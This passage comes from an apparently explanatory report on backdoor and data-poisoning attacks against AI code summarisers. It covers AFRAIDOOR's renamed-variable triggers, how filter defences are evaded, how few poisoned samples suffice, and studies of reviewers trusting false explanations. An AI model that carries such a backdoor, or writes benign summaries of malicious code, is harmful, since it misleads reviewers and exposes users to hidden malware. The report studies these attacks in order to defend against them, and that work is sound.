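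MalParse, a system for Android apps, also builds its explanations from the bottom up. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Semantic Analysis and Categorization of Android Malware*, Walton, Khatun and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarise each function, then each class (a group of related functions) from the function summaries, and then the whole app from the class summaries. Finally, the model labelled the app malicious or benign.

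This layering could spread a single false summary to the levels above it, because the model writes those levels from its own earlier summaries, not from the code. If a backdoor made it describe a data-stealing function as a routine file loader, the theft would be missing from both the class summary and the app summary. An analyst can normally trace a suspicious statement in the app summary back to the function responsible, but here there would be no such statement to trace. This is an inference from the design, as Walton and colleagues did not test a poisoned model.

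They tested three sets of prompts on 100 malicious apps and 100 popular harmless ones. The first set contained no description of what makes an app suspicious. The second listed system functions and permissions that Android malware often uses, and the third described malicious behaviour such as stealing data or loading hidden code.

| Prompts | Harmless apps recognised | Malicious apps recognised | Overall accuracy |
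|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on malware | 92% | 7% | 49.5% |
| Common functions and permissions | 90% | 22% | 56% |
| Malicious behaviour | 76% | 78% | 77% |

With the plain prompts, an untampered model passed 93 of the 100 malicious apps, so an attacker would have had little need for a backdoor. The best prompts still let 22 malicious apps through and raised false alarms on 24 harmless ones. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are out of date. The difference between the prompts is still relevant, because a summary of what an app is for can describe its main purpose accurately and omit the harmful part.

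*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, a survey by Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025), classifies both systems as static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. An analyst who also runs the program in a protected environment has evidence that a false summary cannot alter.

### Summaries in pull requests

Malware analysts are suspicious from the start, because someone has already thought the file worth checking. Developers who review pull requests, by contrast, mostly read honest work by colleagues. They spend an average of more than six hours a week on reviews, according to a study cited in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026).

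Qodo Merge, a commercial review tool, can write pull request descriptions. Wang and colleagues report that one customer, the audio company Kuku FM, finds these descriptions "very useful to verify if the code meets all the requirements". A reviewer who uses a description this way relies on it to check the code as well as to save reading time.

There is a good case for using machine-written summaries in code review. Wang and colleagues describe a shop whose code lets customers redeem a valuable coupon several times. A standard bug detector would probably miss this, because the code runs properly and the detector has no information about the shop's rules. A plain-language summary might make the flaw obvious. But if reviewers rely on the summary to reveal such flaws, a poisoned model can hide one by leaving it out.

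Wang and colleagues call automated summaries ubiquitous in software development, but support this with examples rather than usage figures. Gao and colleagues collect some evidence on AI in code review more broadly. In a sample of 229 review comments from 205 pull requests, reviewers often used ChatGPT's suggestions to support their points, and only 30.7% of the reactions to its answers were negative. A field study at a large company reported that many developers adopted an automated reviewer. None of this evidence gives the share of pull requests that people approve after reading a machine-written description, which is needed to estimate how many decisions a poisoned model could affect.

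### How explanations affect a reviewer's decision

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how explanations influence reviewers. They recruited 34 people online who could program in Python and gave each nine real pull requests from a public collection of algorithms, all changing fewer than 55 lines. The project's maintainers had accepted four and rejected five. Participants had to accept or reject each one and give a reason.

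GPT-4o gave a recommendation for every pull request, with one of three levels of explanation. For three of the pull requests, participants saw only "accept" or "reject". For another three, they also saw review comments, about 320 words on average, on matters such as naming, errors and efficiency. For the remaining three, they saw all of this plus a detailed explanation attached to the relevant lines of code. After each group of three, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

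| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.67% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89.22% | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the system most when it gave full explanations, but they followed it most often when it gave only the review comments. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in trust was between full explanations and none, and the only significant difference in agreement was between review comments and a bare recommendation. The differences in time could easily be due to chance.

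Gao and colleagues suggest that the comments made a recommendation seem reasonable without giving readers much to dispute, while the detailed explanations exposed more of the reasoning to criticism. The written reasons fit this idea, since every response that disagreed with the AI's reasoning or expressed uncertainty about it came from someone who had seen the detailed explanations. One participant overruled the recommendation after noticing that the argument contradicted it.

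If they are right, a short false summary may be more dangerous than a long one, because it contains fewer details that a reviewer could recognise as wrong. The experiment does not establish this, because people followed bare recommendations least, even though these have the fewest details.

Only 3.42% of the reasons participants gave for their decisions referred to the AI, and most of the rest concerned the code itself, such as how readable or correct it was. Yet adding the comments raised agreement by more than 22 percentage points. Asking reviewers whether the summary influenced a bad approval might therefore be of little use.

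The AI's recommendation in the experiment always matched the maintainers' actual decision, so participants who followed it were always right by the study's standard. The experiment therefore cannot show how many would have wrongly approved a pull request because of a false explanation, such as a poisoned summary. Its other weaknesses are that only about half of the participants worked as developers, nobody faced consequences for a bad decision, and a programming error made some pull requests appear too often with certain kinds of explanation.

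### Whether readers notice a false claim

Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers correct and incorrect assertions about code. An assertion is a line stating a condition that should hold at that point in a program, for instance that a total is never negative. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with only 49%, but were about equally confident in both cases. Adding plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit.

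Like a summary, an assertion makes a claim about code that the reader could check. If programmers miss about half of the false assertions in an experiment that asks them to look for errors, they may well miss more during routine work. But the assertions did not disguise malicious code, and the participants were not deciding whether to merge anything. A summary that gets a function's behaviour entirely wrong could also be much easier to spot than a slightly wrong condition.

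Two other experiments support this. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often trusted the insecure suggestions and failed to check them properly, though warnings and security prompts helped. In the other, security experts mostly preferred incident summaries written with AI help, even though more than half of those summaries needed factual corrections.

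*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. To counter this, its own study, which asked business users to judge plain-language explanations of code, told participants to distrust the AI and rewarded them for doing so. A reviewer at work usually has the opposite incentive, because checking takes time.

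Relying on an explainer is reasonable if it is usually right. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a code base written entirely by Anthropic's Claude and found that 91.1% of Claude's explanations of existing mechanisms were accurate. Across all kinds of response, roughly one in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures come from one project and one model, but they suggest what reviewers might experience with a tool that has not been backdoored. Most explanations are accurate, which gives reviewers reason to trust the next one, but mistakes are common enough that a single false explanation would not look like sabotage.

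### Analysts with a local model

Malware analysts might be harder to fool than ordinary developers, but the best available test used students. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model to explain assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out, and tested it with a university class in malware analysis. Of the 63 students who agreed to take part, they excluded three who had returned empty surveys and 17 who had done badly on earlier assignments, leaving 43.

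The students had three hours to work out the purpose of a program written for the study. In its fictional setting, the government had banned all mention of small mammals, and the program planted squirrel pictures, web addresses and a manifesto on a computer to incriminate its owner. One group had comments and a chat assistant from REx86, another had comments and a chat assistant from the original model, and a third had no AI help.

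Among students using REx86, 53% identified the program's purpose, compared with 31% of those using the original model and 33% of those working without AI. These rates correspond to only about eight, five and three students, so the differences could be due to chance. But the students also reported that REx86 helped them understand individual lines better than the original model did, and that difference was statistically significant.

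The original model often gave vague explanations. In a separate example, it suggested that code that only rearranged bits was probably for encryption. Students using this model solved the task about as often as those with no AI, so the weaker explanations did no visible harm, although a study this small could have missed a moderate effect. The study did not include deliberately false comments.

Lea and colleagues say they built REx86 because many analysts work in secure facilities without internet access, and because sending malware or confidential programs to an outside service is risky. They therefore recommend downloading models and running them locally. This protects the files, but it makes some of the most sensitive work depend on downloaded models, and a backdoor in such a model works just as well offline.

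### Security checks that people leave out

A false summary would do little damage if reviewers routinely checked code for security themselves, but early evidence on this was discouraging. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who did not on security-related programming tasks. Those with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks counted in the results, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and the assistant was Codex, an early OpenAI model.

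Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a feature, set up a project or fix a bug, and the instructions did not mention security. Only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the AI's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

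The other twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had weaknesses. They had just discussed security in an interview, so most of them knew what to look for. The paper reports in some places that all 14 engineers left security out of their first prompts, and in another that 12 did. More experienced engineers did no better than the others.

In the interviews, several engineers said they treated the AI like a junior colleague whose work needs checking, which is close to VirusTotal's advice about Code Insight. But they did not always check its work carefully. One engineer admitted that AI tools made him lazy and that he would overlook things instead of reading line by line. Others checked internal or experimental code less strictly than code for customers.

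Both studies concern AI-written code, not summaries of other people's code, and people may be more careful with a stranger's pull request. Fourteen engineers are too few to estimate how often professionals miss security problems, but their sessions suggest that a security check often depends on someone thinking to do it, and a summary that calls the code safe gives the reader another reason to skip it.

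### From trigger to approval

For a poisoned summariser to cause harm, several things have to happen in turn. Malicious code with the trigger must reach the poisoned model. The model must write the false summary, the reviewer must believe it, and no other check may catch the code. Finally, someone must merge the code or clear the file. Write these events as $T$, $F$, $B$, $N$ and $A$. The probability that all of them happen is

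$$P(\text{harm}) = P(T)\,P(F \mid T)\,P(B \mid T,F)\,P(N \mid T,F,B)\,P(A \mid T,F,B,N)$$

where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier events have already happened.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a poisoned model receives code containing its trigger and writes a false summary 95% of the time. The reviewer believes the false summary in half of those cases. Other checks then miss the code 20% of the time, and the reviewer approves it in 90% of the remaining cases. The chance of a harmful approval is $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9$, or 8.55%, so an attack with a 95% success rate could have a much smaller chance of causing harm. If reviewers with an honest summary would have approved the same code 2% of the time, the backdoor adds 6.55 percentage points.

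**The trigger reaches the model.** Even if the reviewer's tool runs the poisoned model, the trigger must survive any processing the tool does to the code first. In a pull request the source code arrives intact, but the reviewer may also notice the trigger. In earlier tests, dead code was easy to notice and altered names were hard to notice. Compiled programs are harder to attack this way because decompilers usually cannot recover variable names, and Code Insight passes on only selected parts of a program. A trigger planted in source code might therefore never reach the model.

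Laboratory evidence that a backdoored model can write a false summary is strong, but it comes from single, harmless functions. Tools for pull requests may have to describe changes across several files, where a backdoor trained on single functions might work less reliably.

**The reviewer believes it.** Kaufman's result suggests that programmers often accept false claims about code, and the experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that explanations can change decisions. But the third factor in the formula is still a guess, because no published experiment seems to have given reviewers planted false summaries of malicious code and counted the wrong approvals. Gao and colleagues propose a larger study that would come close, combining their three amounts of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

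**No other check catches the code.** Whether this is true depends heavily on the setting. VirusTotal shows the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines beside the explanation, and those verdicts would often contradict a false summary. But when the Mac program described above first arrived, every engine passed it and only Code Insight flagged it, so a false summary would have left an analyst on the site with no warning. In code review, tests usually confirm that a program does what it should, and a hidden extra function may not make any of them fail. A second reviewer may help, but less so if both read the same summary.

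Explanations already contribute to decisions to clear files. Microsoft withdrew 30 detections after Code Insight disagreed with its engine, but only after people had reviewed the files by hand. Code Insight was right. The case shows that an explanation can start the process of clearing a file, and that a manual check can come before the final decision.

### The search for real cases

There is no known case of a poisoned summariser misleading a real reviewer. Wang and colleagues describe the steps by which one could cause harm through pull requests, but they cite no incident. The user studies all used tools that had not been tampered with, except the one that altered ChatGPT's answers.

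The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because attackers have easier options. They can hide malicious code from a tired reviewer without a model's help, or rely on a model with no backdoor to make a mistake. It is weaker evidence that none has happened, because a team that found malicious code in its product, which the summary had described as harmless, would most likely blame an ordinary model error. To discover a backdoor, the team would have to keep the exact code and model version, then find which line had changed the summary.

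## 2023 to 2024: triggers hidden in variable names

Dead code adds a line to a function, which people and filters can look for. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that adds no lines. It renames a function's variables, the labels a programmer gives to the values the function works with, and chooses different names for each function. The renaming doesn't change what the function does.

The attack is called AFRAIDOOR, short for "Adversarial Feature as Adaptive Backdoor". The paper describing it appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in January 2024. It later won the journal's best paper award for that year, according to Singapore Management University's *Postgraduate Research Publications with Awards*. The paper's introduction describes the danger that a backdoored summariser could write a benign description for malicious code.

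### Why varied names leave less trace

Older attacks put the same line, or the same kind of line, into thousands of otherwise unrelated functions. This shifts the model's internal representations of those functions in a similar direction, and the spectral filter looks for groups of functions that share such a shift.

Yang and colleagues expect renaming to produce a much weaker pattern. Renaming changes single words, not the program's structure, so each poisoned function stays close to its original. The names differ between functions, so the poisoned functions don't cluster. The names also bring each function slightly closer to functions that the target sentence would accurately describe, which makes the false description less anomalous. The model can learn this shared tendency as its trigger even though no single name appears in every poisoned sample.

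In the earlier example of the filter's scoring, nineteen clean functions lay near 0 and one poisoned function lay at 20, which gave it a score of 361. If the poisoned function lay at 2 instead, the average would be 0.1 and its score would be 1.9², or about 3.6. In a real dataset, many clean but unusual functions would score higher.

Some evidence from code completion, where a model suggests the next lines of a program, supports this. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that the spectral filter seemed to pick out near-duplicates rather than the samples that created the backdoor. If the filter does the same with summarisers, one repeated line would stand out because it makes thousands of functions more alike. But the experiment used only the model's last layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether the filter works.

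### The two-part training objective

The attacker in this scenario supplies poisoned data but has no control over training and doesn't know which model the developer will use. The developer trains in the usual way, by minimising the total error over all the examples. Once some of them are poisoned, that total has two parts:

$$\min_{M}\;\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\sum_{(x'_j,\,\tau)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x'_j),\,\tau\big)$$

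Here $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on one example. $D_c$ contains the clean functions $x_i$ with their proper descriptions $y_i$. $D_p$ contains the functions with triggers, $x'_j$, each paired with the target sentence $\tau$.

The first sum is small when the model describes ordinary functions well, and the second is small when the model writes the target sentence for every function with a trigger. The developer sees only their total and has no reason to separate the two. The two goals barely conflict, provided the model can tell which functions contain a trigger.

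That condition is harder to meet when the trigger is subtle. Yang and colleagues found that functions averaged about 50 tokens when their attack failed and about 77 when it succeeded. A short function has fewer variables to rename, so it carries less of the trigger.

### Results on three models

Yang and colleagues took CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, three models already trained on large amounts of code, and trained them further on 300,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. They poisoned 5% of these, or about 15,000, and kept a separate 15,000 functions for testing. The target sentence was always "This function is to load train data from the disk safely", which has eleven words, the average length of a description in the dataset.

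They compared renamed variables with the two dead-code triggers from 2020, fixed and grammar. Without a defence, both dead-code triggers worked every time on all three models. The table gives the attack success rates for renamed variables without a defence, and for all three triggers after spectral filtering.

| Model | Renamed variables, no filter | Renamed variables, filtered | Fixed dead code, filtered | Grammar dead code, filtered |
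|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.53% | 96.35% | 8.27% | 10.35% |
| PLBART | 93.78% | 91.16% | 8.28% | 8.15% |
| CodeT5 | 95.51% | 91.44% | 8.13% | 10.61% |

Renaming therefore made the attack a few points less reliable but, in this test, made the filter nearly useless. The poisoned models still described ordinary code about as well as clean ones. CodeBERT had the largest loss in BLEU-4, at 0.71 points, and CodeT5 gained 0.05.

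The figures in the preprint's abstract differ somewhat because they average the results for summarisation and a second task, predicting a function's name. The abstract reports that filtering cut the success of dead-code triggers to 10.47% and 12.06%, but for summarisation alone the averages are 8.2% and 9.7%. It also states that around 85% of the renamed samples escape detection. When the filter removed as many examples as there were poisoned ones, nearly 99% escaped on summarisation but only about 70% on name prediction, where the attack's success after filtering fell to 77.05%.

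The journal version's abstract repeats the 85% figure but gives no success rates, only the claim that AFRAIDOOR's rate "remains high" after a defence. Yang and colleagues again included the average success rate for summarisation after filtering, 92.98%, in their abstract when they presented the work at a software engineering conference in November 2025.

A bigger filter did not help much. When the researchers removed half as many examples again, the filter caught 15.4% of the renamed samples if it used one direction of variation, but only 2.42% if it used three. It caught more than 99% of the dead-code samples in either case. (The paper's printed formula for this detection rate could never exceed 67% at that setting, so the figures must be the share of all poisoned samples that the filter caught.)

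Dead-code triggers can also escape the filter when few examples are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the filter caught none of the grammar triggers in the summarisation data, just as it caught none of the renamed variables, but it still caught 89% of the fixed triggers.

### ONION on renamed variables

ONION, which checks code word by word, also had more trouble with renamed variables. The study's detection rates of about 90% or more for dead-code triggers are for the spectral filter, not ONION. When the trigger was a fixed line, 41.58% of the words ONION ranked as most suspicious belonged to the trigger, compared with 21.33% for grammar triggers and 13.22% for renamed variables. These tests assumed that the defender knew how many trigger words each function contained, which a real defender would not.

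Yang and colleagues then deleted the most suspicious words from each function before giving it to the poisoned model. Deleting a single word disabled nearly all the fixed triggers. For grammar triggers in summarisation, deleting one word stopped only 3.33% of attacks, but deleting five stopped more than 95%. Deleting up to five words had little effect on attacks that used renamed variables, probably because that trigger is spread over the whole function.

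### What the low figures for dead code measure

The retrained models may still have had their backdoors, despite success rates of only 8% to 11% after filtering. Yang and colleagues filtered the training data, then also filtered the test functions before giving them to the model, and counted every blocked test function as a failed attack. A model with an intact backdoor would score 8% if the filter blocked the other 92% of the functions with triggers.

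The results for the fixed trigger look very much like this. The three models scored 8.27%, 8.28% and 8.13%. Scores this close are much easier to explain if the filter, which always used CodeBERT's representations, blocked the same functions each time than if each model had forgotten the trigger to a different degree.

Blocking would probably work less well outside the laboratory. The filter ranks examples within a large batch and becomes less effective as the share of poisoned examples shrinks. A company's stream of pull requests might contain only one function with the trigger.

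### A re-test with the opposite result

Le and colleagues, including AFRAIDOOR co-designer Bowen Xu, tested the same three kinds of trigger on Python summarisation in 2025. They calculated the success rate after filtering only from triggered functions that passed the filter, so blocking a function does not lower the rate. They tried 28 combinations of filter settings and compared the best with the settings most studies use.

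| Trigger | 5% poisoned, usual settings | 5% poisoned, best settings | 10% poisoned, usual settings | 10% poisoned, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 0% | 0% | 38.95% | 13.68% |
| Fixed dead code | 98.25% | 28.07% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar dead code | 100% | 4.29% | 100% | 99.02% |

The dead-code results under the usual settings are consistent with the earlier 8% to 11%, because filtering can stop most of the functions with triggers while the model still responds to the rest. But the different ways of counting cannot explain why attacks using renamed variables succeeded more than 91% of the time in the first study and never in the second at the same poisoning rate.

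The settings may explain part of the difference. The re-test usually scored functions along ten directions of variation, while the main results for AFRAIDOOR used one to three. With the best settings for a 5% poisoning rate and 15% of the data removed, only 0.33% of the remaining examples contained renamed variables, so the filter had caught about 94% of such examples. It also discarded at least a tenth of the clean examples, but summary quality hardly changed.

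Le and colleagues argue that a subtle trigger is harder to plant once few poisoned samples are left. Their data partly support this, because renamed variables no longer worked as triggers even though slightly more poisoned samples survived with them than with dead code. However, the success rates may come from quite small groups. For example, 56 successes out of 57 would give a rate of 98.25%.

The re-test doesn't show that the filter is a dependable defence. Averaged over all settings and poisoning rates, the attack with renamed variables still succeeded 82% of the time when the filter used CodeBERT's representations and 71% when it used CodeT5's. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate can't be sure of choosing a setting that works. The claim that renamed variables defeat the spectral filter is therefore true for many settings, but not for the method as a whole. Researchers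 have since moved on to coding-style triggers, which raise the same problem.

AFRAIDOOR may also depend on data that a real attacker would not have. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* that it assumes the attacker's and developer's data follow the same distribution, and they report that it transfers poorly to other datasets. They were presenting a competing attack, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses, but the original experiment did draw both the poisoned and the clean functions from CodeSearchNet. An attacker who poisons public projects cannot know what else a developer will collect.

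### Three engineers search for the poison

Yang and colleagues also tested whether people could find the triggers. They recruited three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, and explained data poisoning to them without describing the triggers. Each engineer searched three sets of 375 training examples, one for each kind of trigger.

On average, the engineers found 4.45% of the samples with renamed variables, 100% of those with fixed dead code and 88.89% of those with grammar triggers. They spent an average of 126 minutes on the renamed variables, 44 minutes on the fixed dead code and 67 minutes on the grammar triggers.

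The individual scores differ by multiples of 6.67%, which suggests that each set contained fifteen poisoned samples. If so, two engineers each found one function with renamed variables and the third found none. Nearly 97% of the samples they marked in that set were clean. The two who found one seem to have marked 20 and 23 samples, and marking that many at random would also have found about one. One engineer said he ended up marking whatever code looked messy.

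The interviews show why dead code was so much easier to spot. After seeing the same error-raising statement for the third time, one engineer used his editor's search to find the other copies. Another recognised some grammar triggers as suspicious but had to keep reading, because no exact search would find the rest. Renamed variables left no repeated line to search for, and the clues were spread through the whole function.

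Three people can show that a task is hard for some engineers, but not how hard it is for engineers in general. If half of all engineers could spot renamed variables, a random group of three would include nobody who could one time in eight. The paper reports that the differences in time and detection are significant at $p<0.01$, which such a small study can't support. Even when all three scores for one trigger are higher than all three for another, a standard rank test gives a one-sided $p$ of 1/20, or 0.05. If the renamed variables are compared with both kinds of dead code together, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/84, or about 0.012.

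The paper doesn't specify whether the engineers saw the descriptions beside the code. If they did, they would have read the same sentence about loading data roughly fifteen times in each set. An engineer who noticed an error-raising statement on its third appearance would probably have noticed the repeated sentence too, so the engineers may well have seen only the code.

Someone cleaning a real training set would have both the code and the descriptions. In the full experiment, about 15,000 of the 300,000 descriptions were the same sentence, so counting repeated descriptions would have put it at or near the top of the list. None of the defences in the study did this. The results therefore show how well the code changes were hidden, but the poisoned examples as a whole were much easier to find.

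### One sentence for every function

The experiment also did not demonstrate the danger described in the paper's introduction. In every successful attack the model wrote the same sentence about loading training data, whatever the function did. The functions came from an ordinary dataset, and the researchers did not select them for being malicious. Nobody judged whether to trust the resulting summaries, since the engineers were looking for poison in training data.

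An attentive reviewer might well think the stock sentence is a mistake and read the code, without suspecting a backdoor. If the reviewer is in a hurry, they might accept the sentence, especially since it includes the word "safely", but the study provides no evidence on how often that would happen.

A believable false summary would have to fit the particular function, mentioning what a reader expects to see while hiding the malicious behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a poisoned model can write such a summary. Their success rates do not show that it can, because repeating a memorised sentence is a much easier task. The model only has to recognise the trigger and can ignore the rest of the function.

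The closest earlier evidence is the 2020 test of dynamic targets, in which models had to add "new" to a correct function name. They succeeded far less often than with a fixed answer. A modern summariser might do much better, because those models were far weaker than today's, but misdescribing a function convincingly is harder than adding one word to a correct name. The result therefore gives little idea of how often a false summary tailored to the function would succeed.

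AFRAIDOOR's 93% success rate after filtering applies to a sentence that many reviewers would probably question. The study gives no success rate for a false summary they would be likely to believe. Estimating an attack's harm by multiplying the 93% by the share of reviewers who believe a plausible false summary would therefore combine figures for two different kinds of summary.

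## 2025: a few poisoned samples prove enough

Yang and colleagues poisoned about 15,000 functions to plant AFRAIDOOR. An attacker who can only publish code and hope that someone collects it is unlikely to place that many. Most earlier experiments had the same weakness, because they poisoned more than 1% of the training data, and in CodeSearchNet's Java portion that means thousands of functions. Wang and colleagues knew of no backdoor study on code models that had gone below 0.1%. They measured how little poison is enough, and presented the results at a conference in Seoul in November 2025 under a new title, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers: How Bad Is It?*

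Researchers found that fewer than ten poisoned functions in a small training set, or twenty in a much larger one, can be enough to backdoor a code-summarisation model, although this depends heavily on the model and how the developer trains it.

### Three models and three triggers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART on Java functions from CodeSearchNet. Most experiments used 10,000 functions for training and another 10,000 for testing. They chose the training size by enlarging the set step by step until all three models matched the BLEU-4 scores in the literature. They trained each model for ten passes over the data with a batch size of 1, which updates the parameters after every example. They chose this batch size partly because it gave the strongest attacks.

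The researchers tested three kinds of trigger: a fixed line of dead code, a line of dead code drawn from a small grammar, and one that CodeT5+ wrote to suit the surrounding function. They placed each trigger after a randomly chosen statement, and wrapped the CodeT5+ trigger in comment marks so that it could not change what the program did. Stripping comments before summarising would therefore remove that trigger but leave the dead code in place.

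### From three poisoned functions to nine

With one poisoned function in 10,000, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, no attack worked. With ten poisoned functions, the attack success rate passed 80% for every combination of model and trigger except PLBART with model-written triggers, where it was 9.4%. For the other combinations, the success rate rose from zero to over 80% between three and nine poisoned functions (0.03% to 0.09%). With fifty, every combination succeeded more than 95% of the time.

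One more poisoned function could make a large difference. With eight poisoned functions, grammar triggers worked on CodeT5 42.4% of the time, and with nine they worked more than 80% of the time. Results this sensitive probably also depend on chance, including which functions the researchers randomly chose to poison. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, found on other code tasks that an attacker who chooses carefully can do better at a 0.1% poisoning rate, so random choice may understate the threat.

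Poisoning fewer samples also makes the backdoor harder to notice. At poisoning rates below 1%, the false trigger rate stayed under 0.2% for CodeT5 and under 0.1% for CodeT5+. At 10%, it reached 1.2% and 0.7%. An attacker who can already succeed by poisoning ten functions in 10,000 therefore gains little from poisoning a thousand, and risks exposing the attack.

Fixed triggers generally worked best and model-written ones worst, presumably because a model learns an unchanging pattern more easily. Model-written triggers also caused more false alarms. With eight poisoned functions, however, CodeT5 responded to 71.1% of the model-written triggers and only 51.4% of the fixed ones.

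The three engineers in the AFRAIDOOR study found fixed dead code more easily than the other triggers, but each set of 375 examples they read seems to have contained about fifteen copies of it. At a poisoning rate of 0.09%, random sets of that size would contain on average about one poisoned function for every three sets, so most readers would never see the line, let alone notice that it repeats.

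### Rare words, longer triggers and repeated passes

Li and colleagues had assumed that triggers made of rare words work better. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed only one word in the fixed trigger's printed message and trained a separate model for each of 96 words. Each word appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of the training functions. Rarer words tended to give higher success rates on CodeT5 and PLBART, but rarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in success on CodeT5 and 16% on PLBART (the correlations between word frequency and success rate were −0.22 and −0.40). On CodeT5+, nearly every word worked, so there was little variation to explain.

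They also tried six symbols that never appeared in the training data, such as Greek letters and emoji, on each of the three models. In 17 of the 18 tests the success rate was above average, and in 16 the trigger never fired by accident. This is probably because a model has already linked a common word to many correct descriptions, while an unknown symbol has no other associations. But a Greek letter in a Java function is unusual enough for a simple search to find.

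Longer triggers also worked better. The researchers added between one and ten words to the fixed trigger and compared the shorter half of the resulting triggers with the longer half. On CodeT5+ at a 0.05% poisoning rate, average success was 2.4% for the shorter triggers and 29.6% for the longer ones. But in another experiment with the same model and poisoning rate, the fixed trigger with no added words worked about 25% of the time. A 0.05% rate means only five poisoned functions, so small changes in wording or chance may matter as much as length.

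The number of passes through the data had a less regular effect. With five poisoned functions, CodeT5 and PLBART showed almost no sign of the backdoor in the first three passes, but the effect grew after that. CodeT5+ learned the fixed trigger faster and responded to it more than 90% of the time after four passes, but only about 25% of the time after ten. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. A model trained repeatedly on the same five functions can memorise them whole and stop relying on the line they share, so that line no longer triggers the backdoor in a new function. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time after a single pass.

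The last two factors apply when the finished model writes a summary. A model gives each possible next word $w$ a score $z_w$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the differences between scores matter. Near zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring word, and at higher values it picks others more often. Suppose that at every step the attacker's word leads a single rival by 3 points. Its probability is about 95% at $T=1$ and 92% at $T=1.2$. The chance of producing all eleven words of the target sentence falls further, from about 59% to 42%.

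Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the success rate of fixed and grammar triggers on CodeT5 when five functions were poisoned. Letting the model choose among more than one candidate word also reduced success, and about half of that drop came from going from one candidate to two. Neither setting had much effect on models poisoned at 0.5% or 5%, where the success rate stayed above 94%. Only exact copies of the target sentence counted as successes, so some of the "failures" at high temperature may have been equally false summaries.

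### Batch size

Developers usually train a model on several examples at a time, a number called the batch size. The training program averages the examples' effects into one change to the model's parameters, called a gradient update. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate across all models and triggers was above 80% with a batch size of 1 and below 5% with a batch size of 32.

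To see why, write the update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the size of the step, and $\nabla L_i$ is the direction in which example $i$ would change the parameters. A poisoned example contributes only $1/B$ of the average. The table counts the updates in one pass through 10,000 functions, ten of them poisoned, if the program shuffles them at random.

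| Batch size | Updates per pass | Updates that include poison (expected) | Weight of one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,000 | almost always 10 | 1/2 |
| 32 | 313 | 9.9 | 1/32 |

Wang and colleagues partly attribute the effect to small batches giving more updates that involve poison. They note that a batch size of 2 could reduce the ten updates to as few as five, but this would require the poisoned functions to fall into the same batches in pairs, which is very unlikely. Even at a batch size of 32, poisoned functions appear in nearly as many updates as at a batch size of 1. They carry less weight in each update, however, because each is combined with 31 clean examples instead of moving the model purely towards the target sentence.

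A larger batch size also reduces the influence of the clean examples. Over ten passes, a batch size of 1 gives 100,000 updates and a batch size of 32 about 3,130. Unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate, the model learns less from all the examples. This seems to have happened to PLBART, whose BLEU-4 score was 2.7 at a batch size of 32, compared with 18.3 normally. A model that can hardly write summaries can't be expected to write the attacker's, so part of the drop to below 5% reflects poor training.

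But CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17 at that batch size. Even if PLBART had contributed no successes at all, an overall average below 5% would put the average for the other two models below 7.5%. Larger batches therefore did weaken the backdoor in models that still worked. (Modern training programs also adjust the size of each step automatically, so the fractions in the table are only a rough guide.)

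### Twenty samples in larger training sets

An attacker who publishes poisoned code controls how many functions it contains but not how much other code the developer collects. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the number of poisoned functions at twenty and enlarged the training set. They chose twenty because half of the projects in the Java dataset contribute at least that many functions, so a single poisoned project could supply them all.

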